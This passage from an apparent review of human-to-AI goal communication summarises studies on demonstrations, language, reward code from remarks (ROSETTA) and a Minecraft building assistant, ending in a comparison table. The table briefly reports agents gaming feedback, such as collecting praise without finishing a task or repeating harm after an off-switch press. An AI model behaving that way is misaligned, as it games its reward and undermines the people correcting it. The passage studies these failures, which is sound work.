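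It also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward can be a poor guide to how well agents trained on it perform. On a task with a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance even though their learned rewards correlated poorly with the true ones, especially when they had learned from demonstrations. On another walking task, the correlation was high but the agents did worse than experts. Performance evidently depends on where the learned reward is wrong as well as how closely it matches the true one overall.

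### Showing against telling

Language is also a code, but the human and the AI already share it before they interact, which removes most of the work of agreeing on an arbitrary code and some of the danger. Messages can also be long. Ten words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 could carry about 100 bits, although grammar and habit rule out most combinations.

In an experiment by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, 164 pairs of people played ten rounds of a game. The learner had eight seconds per round to steer a robot to objects worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's shape and colour determined its value, but the learner didn't know the rule. The teacher could see the values, and after each round either sent chat messages or replayed the round while the learner watched. Half of the conditions also let the teacher see the shapes and colours. The average final scores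 were:

| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so chat from teachers who couldn't see what the learner saw didn't improve scores on average. These teachers could only refer to positions or earlier moves, for example by saying that the first object had been worth −7, which didn't help once the objects changed. Demonstrations worked equally well in both conditions because learners could see the shapes and colours themselves.

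Language has the advantage when the rule is complicated. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) used objects that differed in colour, shape and fill, giving eight kinds, each either good or bad. That allows 256 possible rules, or 8 bits, and one sentence can pick out any of them. For instance, a teacher could write that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good. A teacher who demonstrates this by collecting a filled pink triangle leaves the learner to work out whether the colour, the shape, the fill or some combination matters.

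In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, chat conveyed the rules better than demonstration, and its advantage grew as the rules became more complex. People who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs, hiding the objects' features from the teacher made teaching by chat much less effective but hardly affected demonstrations. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in artificial agents that had to invent their own ways of teaching. They did better with demonstrations on easy tasks and with language on hard ones.

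Demonstrations might have done better if the teachers had designed them to be informative, but three quarters of those in the second experiment simply earned the highest possible score. People can teach more deliberately, as Ho, Littman and colleagues found in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Participants asked to show someone how to cross a grid visited a greater variety of coloured tiles than those who just crossed it. They also revisited squares more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10. Whether a demonstration contains such hints seems to depend on the task and the instructions, so robots shouldn't be designed to rely on them.

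For a household robot, the results suggest using words for features that both the owner and the robot can perceive, and demonstrations for the rest. The owner can simply say "keep away from the cat" if the robot can recognise a cat. If it can't, the owner may have to demonstrate by steering it round the cat's basket. Even then, the robot may learn to avoid the place rather than the cat, as with the missing features discussed earlier.

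### From a remark to a reward function

Large language models allow people to phrase requests casually. Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, built a system that turns a remark about a robot's last attempt into a new reward function:

1. A language model rewrites the remark as a complete instruction, using images of the attempt and the person's earlier requests.
2. The model divides the task into stages that the robot can earn reward for.
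3. A second model writes several versions of the reward function as computer code.
4. A simulated robot arm trains on different versions, and the person picks the result they like best from videos.

One person asked whether a ball could start further back, and then said, "no, get it to the center." The rewriting step had to resolve "it" to the ball, interpret "no" as a complaint about the attempt rather than the goal, and keep the earlier request that the ball start further back.

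The researchers tested ROSETTA on 116 requests, in sequences of two to four. It achieved 86% human satisfaction, and did better than two earlier systems on every type of request except corrections, which those systems were built for. The trained robots achieved the goal written in the code 87% of the time on average, but when experts checked whether the code matched the request, the score was only 78%. Removing the rewriting step seemed to make training more successful, because the system then often left the old reward function almost unchanged, and the robot succeeded at something the person no longer wanted.

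In ROSETTA's last step, the person gives a discrete signal by choosing among three videos. This choice conveys at most 1.58 bits, far less than a sentence can, but it lets the person reject a misreading after seeing its consequences. Similarly, the agent in the paperclip game announced its planned batch before carrying it out. A newer approach resolves the ambiguity earlier with a clarifying question, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant does. Language suits both methods because the person can use it again to explain what was wrong.

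### Goals inferred from ordinary work

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant infers the plan of a house from what the player builds, so the player doesn't need to send it any messages. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the past actions of the player and the assistant to estimate which type of block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. The assistant then uses these estimates to simulate possible moves and chooses one that leads to a high expected reward.

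It can help long before it knows the whole plan. A correct block earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1, so if the assistant is right with probability p, the immediate expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Ignoring later effects, the assistant should therefore place a block once it estimates a more than 50% chance that the block is correct. Digging a foundation requires much less information about the house than adding decorations. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to learn prediction and action together, mostly learned that building was risky. The best version of this method built about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

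Sixteen people then built a house repeatedly, alone and with different assistants, and rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper, a method developers often use to begin training chatbots, averaged 1.7, and an experienced human player averaged 4.0. Participants were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from the blocks they broke. Breaking a block corrects the assistant without extra effort, because it is also part of building the house.

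The assistant's performance depended heavily on its model of the player. Assistants trained with players that chose nearly optimal moves did worst when the researchers tested them with other simulated players. Those nearly optimal players finished 99% or more of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Players that only imitated people were too slow, finishing about 41%. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results by combining imitation with planning, which raised the figure to 75%. This suggests that adjusting β alone, as Ghosal and colleagues did on their grids, may not be enough for long tasks.

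Research on human decisions also suggests that theory helps when data is scarce. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review attempts to predict which of two gambles people will choose. Psychologists' theories tended to beat standard machine learning when there was data on 90 pairs of gambles. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network beat every existing theory, but a mixture of classic theories matched the network and needed much less data. Laidlaw and colleagues had recordings of only 18 building sessions, so it makes sense that their model of the player benefited from some theory.

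### The methods side by side

Ghosal and colleagues leave the person's effort out of their model, and none of the experiments above measured it across all the methods, so the entries in the effort column below are judgements. In the other columns, a dagger marks a judgement, and entries without one are based on a named work or a calculation in the text. The information figures come from different tasks, so they show what each method can do but don't rank the methods.

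| Method | Information per use | Effort | What it cannot express | How badly a misreading can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary code | Up to log₂ k bits with k signals | Low to send, high to agree on | Anything missing from the codebook† | No limit, according to Hadfield-Menell |
| Rating or praise | About 2.5 bits for a simple quality, in the studies Miller reviewed | Low | What the person is comparing the behaviour with† | The agent collects praise and never finishes, as in Ho and colleagues' dog game |
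| Comparison | At most 1 bit | Low | How much better one option is, if answers are consistent | The agent chooses the wrong model for this person, as Whitfill and Slocum proved |
| Demonstration | 2 bits in the grid, more with more possible behaviours | High if the controls are awkward | Complex rules, which learners simplified in Sumers and colleagues' later study | The agent infers the opposite of the truth, as in Freedman and colleagues' worst case |
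| Correction | 1.3 bits in the grid | Moderate, but someone has to watch | A goal that a small change can't reveal† | The agent turns a one-off push into a general rule† |
| Off switch | At most 1 bit, and 0.5 in the grid | One press, but someone has to watch | What the agent should do instead | The agent gives up something harmless, or repeats the harm another way† |
| Language | 8 bits in a sentence about coloured shapes | Low | Features that the two sides don't both perceive, as Sumers and colleagues found | No better than no teaching in the chat game, but worse if a capable agent acts on it† |
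| Ordinary actions | Depends on the task, but enough for Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant to build about a quarter of a house | None beyond the task | The difference between goals that call for the same act | The agent completes the wrong goal, as in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game |
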